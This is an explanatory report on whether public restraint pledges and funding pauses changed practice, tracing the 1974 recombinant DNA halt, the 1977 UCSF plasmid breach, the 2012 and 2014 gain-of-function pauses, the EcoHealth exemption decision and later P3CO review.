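# What happened inside organizations after public pledges to slow or restrict a technology

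## What a restraint pledge is and how to tell whether it changed anything

A restraint pledge is a public promise by an organization or a profession to stop, delay, limit or refuse work on a technology. Molecular biologists made an early one in 1974, when they agreed to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Influenza researchers paused some of their virus work in 2012, and Google promised in 2018 not to build artificial intelligence (AI) for weapons. Several technology companies restricted their sales of facial recognition from 2020, and AI developers have since promised to hold back models that they cannot make safe. Such pledges are easy to make, and outsiders can rarely tell from the announcement whether projects, budgets, staffing, contracts or release decisions then change.

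An organization that makes a restraint pledge chooses the terms itself, and usually no authority can punish it for breaking them, as one could if it broke a law. A contract differs from a pledge because it involves a customer or funder who can sue or stop paying. A pledge also differs from a call for others to act, because the organization restricts its own work. The early history of recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources) includes a call, a pledge and a set of contract-like rules. In July 1973 Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, the chairs of a conference on nucleic acids, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of the participants to ask for a committee on the hazards (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). This was only a call for others to act, since the participants did not give up any experiments by approving the letter.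 A year later Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to "join with the members of this committee" in deferring two kinds of experiment. This was a pledge because they also committed themselves to the deferral. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety rules for its grantees. A laboratory that ignored them put its grants at risk, much as it would under a contract.

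People use the word "moratorium" for both temporary suspensions and bans. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan treated the 1974 halt as the classic true moratorium, a suspension while experts work something out. He noted that other people use the word to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

### Eight design features

Pledges differ in eight ways that affect whether they constrain anyone. The trigger is the event or measurement that obliges the organization to act; a pledge that applies from the day of publication needs none. Scope is the range of projects, products or customers that the pledge covers. The scope decision is the judgment about whether a particular case falls within that range, and the person who makes it often works for the organization and wants the project to go ahead. A deadline or, if there is none, an end condition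 determines how long the restraint lasts.

An American funding rule from the same period, though not a pledge, shows how much a restriction's effect depends on its scope and duration. Federal regulations barred government money for research on in vitro fertilization unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. When the board ceased to exist in 1980, the review requirement became, in effect, a ban on federal funding. Because the rule covered only federal money, private clinics carried on, and analysts for Congress concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the work.

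A measurable quantity, such as a share of a budget or a number of months, lets an outsider tell whether the organization kept its word, which nobody can do with a promise to act "responsibly". A named owner is a person or office responsible for carrying out the pledge and answering for it. An outside check is someone from outside the organization who can inspect and report. An exit clause lets the organization suspend or weaken the pledge under stated conditions, such as a competitor going ahead. The last feature, cost of breach, is whatever the organization or its staff would lose by breaking the pledge, which need not be a fine. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in violation of federal rules. He resigned as department chair and lost several grants, but Cook-Deegan judged that the main damage was to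 his reputation.

The features depend on one another. An exact number is of little use if only the organization can see the accounts, and an outside inspector can't check much against a promise so vague that any conduct satisfies it.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization adopts a policy in public but its daily practice stays the same. Meyer and Rowan (1977) introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* to explain why so many organizations have similar formal structures but work so differently in practice. Organizations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that people around them regard as proper, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. Those procedures often get in the way of the work, so managers let daily practice diverge from them. Meyer and Rowan argued that this separation helps the organization keep its legitimacy. It also gives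 managers a reason to avoid close inspection, which might reveal the gap.

On this account, a restraint pledge can serve its purpose for the organization as soon as it is announced. This does not by itself imply bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

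Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. The usual form is a gap between policy and practice, where a rule exists but staff do not follow it. The other is a gap between means and ends, where staff follow the rule but it fails to serve its purpose. Cline's case contains an example of the second. Before he went abroad, he and his collaborators planned to avoid review under the recombinant DNA rules by cutting the DNA into fragments before giving it to patients, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. The plan would have complied with the letter of a safety rule, but Cook-Deegan considered the altered procedure arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patient.

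An outsider can find the first gap by comparing what staff did with what the policy required. To find the second, the outsider starts from full compliance and asks whether the hazard shrank.

### Which evidence to trust

A company's own disclosure is the weakest evidence of what it did, because it can't show on its own whether the company followed its stated policy. It does record the date and wording of a claim, which is useful if other evidence later contradicts it. A disclosure deserves more weight when the company admits something to its own disadvantage.

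Budget and staffing records are harder to embellish, because accountants and payroll offices keep them for other purposes. They can show that a team shrank or that money moved, but not what the remaining people worked on. Sworn testimony can cover that, and witnesses face cross-examination and risk a penalty if they lie. But witnesses forget, and those with a stake in the outcome may slant their accounts.

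For that reason, internal documents from the time are usually better evidence than testimony their writers give years later. Some become public through leaks, where the leaker chooses the pages, and others through lawsuits, where each side can demand documents the other would rather leave out. The absence of a document proves much less. In 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found through a records request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for the recombinant DNA work of Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School. Newspapers and a Senate committee took up the apparent violation. Thomas was open about thinking the dangers were imaginary, which probably counted against him. NIH froze his recombinant DNA funding for five months, and then investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

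An outside auditor can compare policy with practice across many cases, but only within the access the organization grants and the questions it agrees to. The test purchase, in which an outsider tries to buy what the organization has promised not to sell, comes closest to direct observation. A completed sale disproves a claim of total refusal, but a single refusal is almost no evidence of how the organization treats other customers. The method is useless for research that nobody sells.

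### The counterfactual problem and four outcomes

Even if good evidence shows that the work stopped, the organization might have stopped it without the pledge, because the project was failing, a law was coming, or managers had already decided to end it and saw a chance to take credit. Researchers who study large numbers of firms in voluntary programs compare members with similar firms that did not join. A single pledge may offer no such comparison, so the analyst must rely on timing and motive. The evidence that a pledge had an effect is strong if work was under way on the day of the pledge and ended soon after, and stronger if rivals without a pledge continued. A project that the organization had already dropped is not evidence of an effect. The best evidence is a document in which a manager rejects a specific project and cites the pledge as the reason, but such documents seldom become public.

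A pledge *changed practice* if work within its scope stopped or shrank as promised and there is reason to think that the work would otherwise have continued. It *changed practice in part* if only some of the covered work changed, or if the restraint ended sooner than promised. A pledge was *absorbed* if it remained in force but the organization did what it would have done without it. This can happen because the organization broke the pledge, interpreted its scope narrowly, or had never wanted to do what it prohibited. A pledge was *withdrawn* if the organization canceled it or rewrote it to permit what it had ruled out. An organization can withdraw a pledge after any of the other outcomes, for example after it has changed practice for three years. These four outcomes describe the organization's conduct, and whether that conduct served its aim is a separate question, which Bromley and Powell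 raise.

### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment that would put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and that autumn Berg postponed this part of the work. Within two years the technique had become far easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and exchange, and got the hybrid into *E. coli*. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had postponed, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

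Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and the journal *Science* published its letter on July 26. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signers, so the people best placed to do the experiments were promising not to. In terms of the eight features, the pledge looked like this:

| Feature | The 1974 halt |
|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the halt applied at once |
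| Scope, and who decides it | Type 1: new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they lacked, or new combinations of resistance. Type 2: DNA from animal viruses joined to DNA that copies itself. Each scientist judged his or her own case |
| Deadline | No date; an end condition, and a request for an international meeting early in 1975 |
| Measurable quantity | None |
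| Named owner | None for compliance |
| Outside check | None beyond colleagues and journals |
| Exit clause | None apart from the end condition |
| Cost of breach | Standing among colleagues; no formal penalty |

The end condition was loose. Near the start of the letter, Berg and colleagues asked for a delay until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to prevent spread. The last paragraph required only "attempts" at evaluation, followed by "some resolution" of the open questions. The halt was also narrower than people often remember. It did not cover joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, the route to most of the medically useful results; the signers asked only that scientists weigh such plans carefully. But a misprint in the British journal *Nature* dropped a word from the letter, and Ephraim Anderson, who had long worked on plasmids in London,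 thought it forbade his own research and protested at once.

The clearest individual evidence of what laboratories stopped comes from Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. A month after the letter appeared, he sent its signers a 16-page memorandum, with hundreds of copies to other biologists, in which he pledged to stop the Type 1 experiments he was then doing and not to begin any of Type 2. This is better evidence than most because it is dated and concerns work already under way, though it is still a scientist's own report of his intentions. For the field as a whole, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan says that no violations of the voluntary phase are known. The evidence supports his more cautious claim, since nobody inspected laboratories in those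 months.

The 1974 halt seems to have changed practice, though it covered only two kinds of experiment for about seven months. The plasmid requests and Curtiss's memorandum show that some scientists were about to do the forbidden experiments and at least one was already doing them. Berg's own experiment doesn't count as a change, because he had shelved it almost three years before the halt. Cook-Deegan attributed the good record of compliance at first to fear of the hazard, and soon also to an understanding that a breach could lose the whole field its public support. He doubted that scientists would have tolerated heavier or less flexible limits for long.

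The pause ended at the Asilomar conference center in California, where about 150 scientists met from February 24 to 27, 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The evidence had changed little. According to Fredrickson, who was NIH director in 1977 and so an interested party, scientists did not dismiss theideathat the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could be converted into a dangerous one as a serious hazard until that year. But the meeting did have a plan for containment, which included weakened plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people, including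 Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement.

This was arguably a withdrawal. The signers had promised to wait for an evaluation or for means of containment, and they read that condition generously when they went back to work with a containment design that was still mostly on paper. But stricter terms replaced the pledge. Within a day of the conference's close, an NIH advisory committee adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. The guidelines set the physical containment for each class of experiment and specified which plasmids researchers could use, each of which NIH had to certify first. The lead scientist on a project had to report problems in writing to NIH and to a biosafety committee at the institution, so at least formally, someone was now responsible for following the rules and someone else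 could check.

### The breach of 1977

In mid-January 1977 the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a new plasmid built by Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Boyer phoned the news to a colleague, who phoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher racing to clone the rat insulin gene. Ullrich took the provisional approval as permission to use the plasmid. William Rutter, the department chair, agreed to the plan without checking, and a second researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the growth hormone gene.

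The public account that autumn was brief. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the experiment as soon as they realized their error, and that other scientists were surprised at how fast the group had finished. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

A patent suit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly produced a much less flattering account. Notebooks, files and letters came before a federal judge, who found in his 1995 ruling, which Cook-Deegan reprints, that Ullrich and others learned on February 4 that pBR322 was not certified but kept growing and examining their clones. The university conceded that experiments continued until at least March 3. In mid-March Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and later testified that the call was meant "to convey the fact, but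 not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich said that he disposed of the clones on March 19. But in registered letters of March 22 and 25, Rutter and the laboratory's director, Howard Goodman, recorded a decision to keep the purified DNA and continue sequencing it. Both men testified that they had destroyed the DNA too, but the judge believed the letters instead.

He also found that the group had published pBR322 data under another plasmid's name. NIH certified that plasmid, pMB9, on April 18, and the manuscript went to *Science* three weeks later. Walter Gilbert, the expert who matched the sequences, had led a rival team in the insulin race, which is a reason for caution. But Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that one of the matches was highly unlikely to be chance. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit overturned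 the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable, reasoning that a breach of NIH guidelines has no bearing on whether an invention deserves a patent. The university still disputed that it had used the pBR322 data, and the court wrote only that the plasmid "appears to have been used".

This broke a funder's rule. The voluntary halt had ended two years earlier, and since insulin is an ordinary animal gene, cloning it would have fallen only under the signers' plea for careful thought. The case is an unusually complete example of decoupling because it shows a gap between policy and practice and another between means and ends. The first gap came from confusion until February 4 and, on the judge's findings, from choice after that. The second appeared when the laboratory redid the experiment by the rules, using a certified plasmid that, according to Cook-Deegan, was technically less safe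 than the pBR322 it replaced.

Neither of the new safeguards caught the problem. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumors through a technician in May, and his committee received an incomplete account in June. William Gartland, who ran the responsible NIH office, apparently learned of it on September 9, when a reporter for *Science* called him. Written rules required reporting, yet the decisive papers became public only after eighteen years and a lawsuit. The voluntary halt of 1974 carried no reporting duty and never led to a lawsuit, so its clean record rests largely on the word of the people who took part.

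## Pauses on gain-of-function virus research, 2012 to 2017

In January 2012, influenza researchers followed the example of the 1974 halt and agreed to stop a small class of experiments on bird flu. The experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. Most such research is ordinary microbiology, and the dispute concerns work that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. In 2014 the US government, which funded much of the disputed work, announced its own pause. Because of the public funding, this period is better documented than the 1974 halt, and the records include emails in which officials decided whether a particular project fell under the pause.

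### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them. In late 2011 scientists learned that two laboratories had made versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air after only a few mutations. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, had achieved something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had sponsored both projects.

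Critics feared that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon, or that the virus might escape by accident. In December 2011 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. It reversed itself three months later, and both papers appeared in full in mid-2012.

The fear of an accident lasted longer. Consultants hired by NIH later compared altered viruses with natural ones. They concluded, according to the minutes of NSABB (2016), that natural bird flu viruses and coronaviruses spread too poorly among people to cause a global outbreak. An experiment that makes these viruses more transmissible can therefore add a great deal of risk. Fouchier objected that the estimates were hypothetical, because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the viruses, and that the consultants had ignored the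 extra precautions in laboratories like his.

### The researchers' halt of 2012

On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that for 60 days they agreed not to do any research that would make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. The letter did not mention holding back the two papers, and it did not restrict research on other strains of bird flu.

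The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* lists signers from the United States, China, Japan, Canada, Hong Kong and four European countries. Most of them probably had little research to stop. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, said only four or five research groups were doing this kind of work when the halt began. But the signers included the two groups at the center of the dispute, which had the most to lose.

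Fouchier also acknowledged that he and the other organizers were worried the government would move to stop the research, which gave them a reason to act first. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced on the same day that they would abide by the halt too. The letter's effect is therefore harder to isolate, because NIH could have withheld money from both groups even if the scientists had promised nothing.

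Fauci thought 60 days was a reasonable start and said that researchers were concerned about an open-ended moratorium. Within a month, the pause had become open-ended. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting on February 16 and 17 recommended that it continue until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. The pause would now end when governments had set those conditions, but nobody had specified which governments.

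By October the organizers wanted to end the pause. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to extend the halt until every country had decided on its safety rules. Advisers to the Dutch government had confirmed that the existing safeguards in Rotterdam were adequate. Canada had decided to require its highest level of containment, and the United States was still reviewing its rules.

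The halt ended on January 23, 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, a letter with 40 signatories, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared the halt's aims "met in some countries" and close to being met in others. They told scientists not to restart where the authorities had yet to decide, which ruled out the United States and US-funded work abroad. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a persistent critic of such research, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature* conceded in an editorial that an independent analysis was still lacking. As at Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to resume work judged for themselves whether they had met the condition for doing so.

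#### Who could restart, and when

When a laboratory could restart its experiments depended on who funded them. Fouchier planned to use European money to resume, within weeks, the work that NIH did not fund, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. He was waiting for "a new order of ferrets", according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* (2013). The NIH-funded work in his laboratory had to wait, as did Kawaoka's transmission research, which NIH also funded.

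Fauci had predicted this split in December 2012, when he said that researchers without NIH money would end the halt first, as Zielinska reported. He also insisted that "the government doesn't have a moratorium." Two days after the scientists' letter, however, Collins and Fauci (2013) announced in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* that US-funded researchers at home and abroad had agreed not to resume until the health department finished its funding rules. For scientists who depended on NIH, this would have had nearly the same effect as a government moratorium. The department released the rules on February 21, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013), so US-funded research stayed paused for at least four weeks longer.

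#### What the laboratories did meanwhile

The clearest case of the halt preventing an experiment was at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, where Hualan Chen, one of the signers, worked. In May 2013, researchers there published a study of hybrids between H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. They had not tested the hybrids in ferrets, a better model of human flu, because of the halt, according to CIDRAP News' *Study* (2013). They said they had finished all the published experiments before the halt began.

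Both statements come from the laboratory itself, and the paper appeared more than 15 months after the halt started, so readers have to trust the laboratory about the dates. The lack of ferret results gives some support to its account, because ferret experiments were the obvious next step and a team quietly ignoring the halt would have had good reason to include them.

The halt covered only H5N1, so it did not restrict similar work on other viruses. In April 2014 a team led from the University of Maryland reported that it had made H7N1, another bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets without becoming less virulent. CIDRAP News' *Experiments render H7N1 virus more contagious in ferrets* does not date the experiments, but the team could have done them at any time in 2012 without breaking the promise.

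Within that scope, the halt seems to have changed practice in the few laboratories that had relevant work to stop. Fouchier and Kawaoka had planned follow-up experiments and were openly impatient to begin them, but the halt lasted about six times as long as they had first promised. The best test is Fouchier's work with non-American funding, which NIH did not control. In January 2013 he spoke of resuming this work, which implies that he had stopped it too. The evidence that work stopped comes from what the scientists told reporters, and no inspector checked their laboratories.

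### The US funding pause of 2014

The next pause followed a series of accidents with dangerous pathogens. In June 2014 as many as 75 CDC staff may have come into contact with live anthrax, and a few weeks later government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). A mishap with bird flu at a government laboratory added to the alarm. The incidents "did not involve GOF studies per se", as NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) acknowledged, but they made officials less sure that even the best laboratories could contain a dangerous virus.

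On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. (MERS and SARS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause covered every kind of influenza, so it was much wider than the researchers' halt. It exempted studies of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to strengthen them. It also excluded computer models and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

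The government could restrict its own spending, but it only "encouraged" scientists who already had money, from any source, to pause voluntarily. That wording understates the pressure on NIH grantees. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) stated that the agency would provide no "new or continuation funding" for covered research. NIH usually pays long grants in yearly installments, so a scientist who ignored the request risked losing the next one. Contractors had no such choice. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) reported that covered work under contract had already stopped.

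The head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security." A scientist who wanted an exemption first approached the program officer responsible for the grant. Agency staff considered whether the pause covered the experiments, then whether they might qualify for an exemption, and passed likely cases to the director. The agency that had chosen to fund a project therefore also decided whether the pause covered it and whether to exempt it.

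Officials planned to spend six months getting advice from NSABB and the National Academies and three more months writing a permanent policy, but the process took more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that the pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department introduced P3CO review, its procedure for judging proposed research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

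#### How many projects stopped

Published counts of the affected projects differ. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions. In Senate testimony, Ebright also gave 18, with "at least" seven exempted. But NIH director Francis Collins told reporters in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had eventually funded ten of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the ten concerned influenza and five MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), which drew on *The New York Times*.

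The lower figures probably come from early in the pause. In its answers of November 2014, the government described 18 as the number of projects that NIH had "initially identified", and warned that it might change as officials reviewed the experiments with each investigator. Collins was speaking at the end of the pause, when he could count later additions and exemptions. Ebright's "at least" is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has published a list of projects that would settle the question. The share of stopped projects that received exemptions was 39% on the early figures and 48% on Collins's.

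NIH quickly exempted some research from the pause, releasing MERS studies and some flu work by late December 2014 (Root, 2014, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*). One beneficiary was Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland, who wanted to adapt the MERS virus to sicken mice so that he could test drugs and vaccines on them. Even some supporters of the pause did not want to stop all the research it covered. Thomas Inglesby, a public health expert who had criticized other attempts to modify viruses, thought it reasonable to let the coronavirus work proceed because it did not aim to make the virus more contagious to people.

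#### What happened to the rest

Collins thought the 11 remaining studies were "probably obsolete" by the end of 2017 and that scientists who wanted to resume would likely reapply, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. If so, some experiments never took place in the form that NIH had agreed to fund. Fouchier, who had not applied for an exemption when the first ones were granted, told NPR's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) that his NIH-funded work had been "on hold for several years now".

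Kawaoka's laboratory illustrates what the pause allowed and what it blocked. In October 2017 his team reported that H7N9, a bird flu virus taken from a patient who had died, could spread between ferrets and kill them. The pause allowed this work because the team was studying viruses virtually identical to those found in the patient. Kawaoka said he could not take the next step, finding out which mutations mattered, in the United States. "We can't do the experiments to find out why," he said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Veterinary Medicine's *H7N9 Influenza is Both Lethal and Transmissible in Animal Model for Flu* (2017). He opposed the pause and had an interest in publicizing how it hindered research. Still, he named a specific line of work that he would have pursued without it, which is close to the best evidence an outsider can get.

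Some grants continued even though the pause stopped experiments they covered. In its October 2014 notice, the NIH told program officers to consider whether a grantee could redirect a project to experiments outside the pause, and two influenza awards were redirected this way. They paid for other research while the disputed experiments were on hold until the review that began after 2017. Someone who checked only whether the grants were still running could easily conclude that the pause had not affected them.

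The funding pause partly changed practice. It held up flu research for three years in at least two leading laboratories, but nearly half of the projects it stopped went ahead before it ended. When Collins lifted the pause, he played down the difference, telling reporters that NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function work throughout and that the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process".

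### The EcoHealth decision of 2016

A project needed an exemption only if officials decided that the pause covered it. The best-documented such decision concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit with a five-year NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses. Part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where the experiments took place.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* made the internal emails public. The group campaigns on risky virus research and sued NIH to get the records. It chose which messages to quote, and most of the experts in its article are critics of the agency. The emails are stronger evidence than the article's commentary because they date from the time of the decision.

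In a May 2016 progress report, filed a month late, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had built two chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different strains. The partners had made them in September 2015, eleven months into the pause, by putting genes from newly found bat viruses into WIV-1, a bat coronavirus related to SARS. EcoHealth proposed to test how well the chimeras infected cells and mice that carried human genes, and to build similar chimeras from MERS. Erik Stemmy, the NIAID program officer, and Jenny Greer, a grants specialist, asked whether the pause applied.

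EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, answered on June 8. He wrote that the chimeras were SARS-*like* and so fell outside the pause, that nobody had shown WIV-1 to infect people, and that a 2015 study suggested the new viruses should not be more harmful in animals. He considered it highly unlikely that the MERS chimeras would cause disease. He said his team would stop at once and tell NIH if any chimera proved more harmful. Daszak also cited a paper published three months earlier but did not mention its conclusion that WIV-1 and its close relatives could infect people directly.

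On June 30 Stemmy summarized the plan and Daszak's assurances for more than a dozen colleagues on an informal review committee and asked for "any concerns". The committee included several managers from NIAID, the institute that funded the grant. Linda Lambert, who ran the respiratory diseases branch, replied five days later that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She wrote that the MERS work was "where the potential for GoF lies", but that Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". Three others replied that they agreed or had no concerns. One of them, the division's deputy director Irene Glowinski, asked the next day whether any of the money was going to China, and Stemmy told her that most of it was.

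Greer sent the approval on July 7, a week after the committee received the question. Her letter required the researchers to stop and notify NIAID and the Wuhan laboratory's biosafety committee if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the parent virus that formed its backbone. Daszak thanked her and wrote that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted."

Some of the hardest questions came after the letter had gone out. Glowinski asked whether NIH needed to approve the high-containment laboratory in Wuhan. Dennis Dixon, another NIAID branch chief, asked whether a chimera with a SARS gene counted as a "select agent", a pathogen that laboratories may handle only with special federal approval. He thought he might have to check with the CDC, but nobody did. When Stemmy said that only one gene was involved, Dixon replied that the work "should be OK" if that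 gene was not the sole cause of disease.

The committee therefore based its decision on the grantee's own description of its experiments, its selection of the literature and its promise to stop. The emails show no independent risk assessment or outside reviewer. Officials did catch one error in Daszak's letter, which named a biosafety committee in North Carolina as the overseer of work in Wuhan. When Stemmy asked about it, Daszak called it "a clerical error."

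NIH argues that the experiments did not meet the definition in the pause, as Fauci and Daszak both said in testimony to Congress. The definition concerned what scientists could reasonably anticipate, so a surprising result would not prove that officials were wrong at the time. Officials had some published evidence that the chimeras would be weaker, and they attached a stopping rule in case that evidence was misleading. Jeffery Taubenberger, who became acting director of NIAID, has since said that "very reasonable, very well-informed people" could disagree about where to draw the line. The viruses were also too genetically distant from the one that caused the COVID-19 pandemic to have given rise to it.

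This defense is stronger for the SARS-like chimeras than for the MERS ones. The policy referred to "SARS viruses" without mentioning their relatives in bats, so Lambert's reading was at least possible, though Ebright calls it a "deliberate misrepresentation". But the policy named MERS, and Lambert saw a potential gain of function there. She was reassured by Daszak's promise to stop if a virus became more dangerous. That promise would take effect only once the more dangerous virus existed, whereas the pause was meant to prevent federal funding of experiments that might reasonably be expected to create one.

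The stopping rule failed. EcoHealth's report for the fifth year of the grant showed that one SARS-like chimera had become far more infectious than WIV-1 in mice with human genes, at times exceeding the limit in Greer's letter. According to the health department, EcoHealth neither stopped the experiment nor reported the result immediately. In a January 2023 audit, the department's inspector general found that NIH and EcoHealth had not monitored the grant effectively and that the fifth-year report had arrived almost two years late. To enforce the limit, NIH had relied on measurements from a laboratory it did not inspect and on prompt reports from a grantee whose previous disclosure had come eight months after the work was done.

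## Federal review and suspension of gain-of-function projects, 2017 to 2026

When the health department ended the funding pause in December 2017, it introduced P3CO review, under which officials judged risky proposals one at a time. The White House ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and in July 2026 it banned federal money for a broad class of pathogen experiments. These measures were conditions set by a funder, not restraint pledges, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. Comparing pledges with these measures helps show which weaknesses of pledges come from being voluntary and which would persist under a binding rule.

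### How P3CO review worked

P3CO review covered proposals that officials expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death in many people. The 2014 pause was broader because it applied whether or not the strengthened virus could start a pandemic.

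Much of what outsiders know about the review process comes from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A proposal first needed approval from a biosafety or review committee at the scientist's institution. NIH then sent it to peer reviewers, who judged its scientific merit and whether its safety plans were adequate. If NIAID was considering a proposal that involved a potential pandemic pathogen, a NIAID committee decided whether the health department needed to review it. If so, the applicant could go ahead with the review, change or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal.

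If the applicant went ahead, NIAID sent the proposal to the department with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A departmental panel, the P3CO Review Group, decided whether the research was acceptable for funding and could recommend changes. NIAID then made the funding decision. The panel was independent of NIAID, which wanted to fund the work, but it saw only what NIAID sent.

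### The four projects

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of the health department that coordinates the reviews. Its *Research Reviews* lists all four projects that reached the panel.

| Project | Referred | Panel's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; its support has since ended |
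| Transmissibility of avian influenza viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; its support ended in August 2020 |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other parts, until March 2021 |
| Proposal that ASPR does not name | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded nothing |

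The two projects that the panel approved were the influenza awards that NIH had redirected to other research during the 2014 pause. Both had passed peer review in 2013. The panel concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. It recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID wrote them into the terms of the awards. NIAID released the money more than four years after the pause began.

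The panel approved neither of the new proposals. These rejections of specific projects come close to the best kind of evidence that a restriction has an effect. But ASPR withholds information about the proposals because the work was not funded, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the experiments were. ASPR's account also doesn't rule out that the applicants later did the work with private or foreign money.

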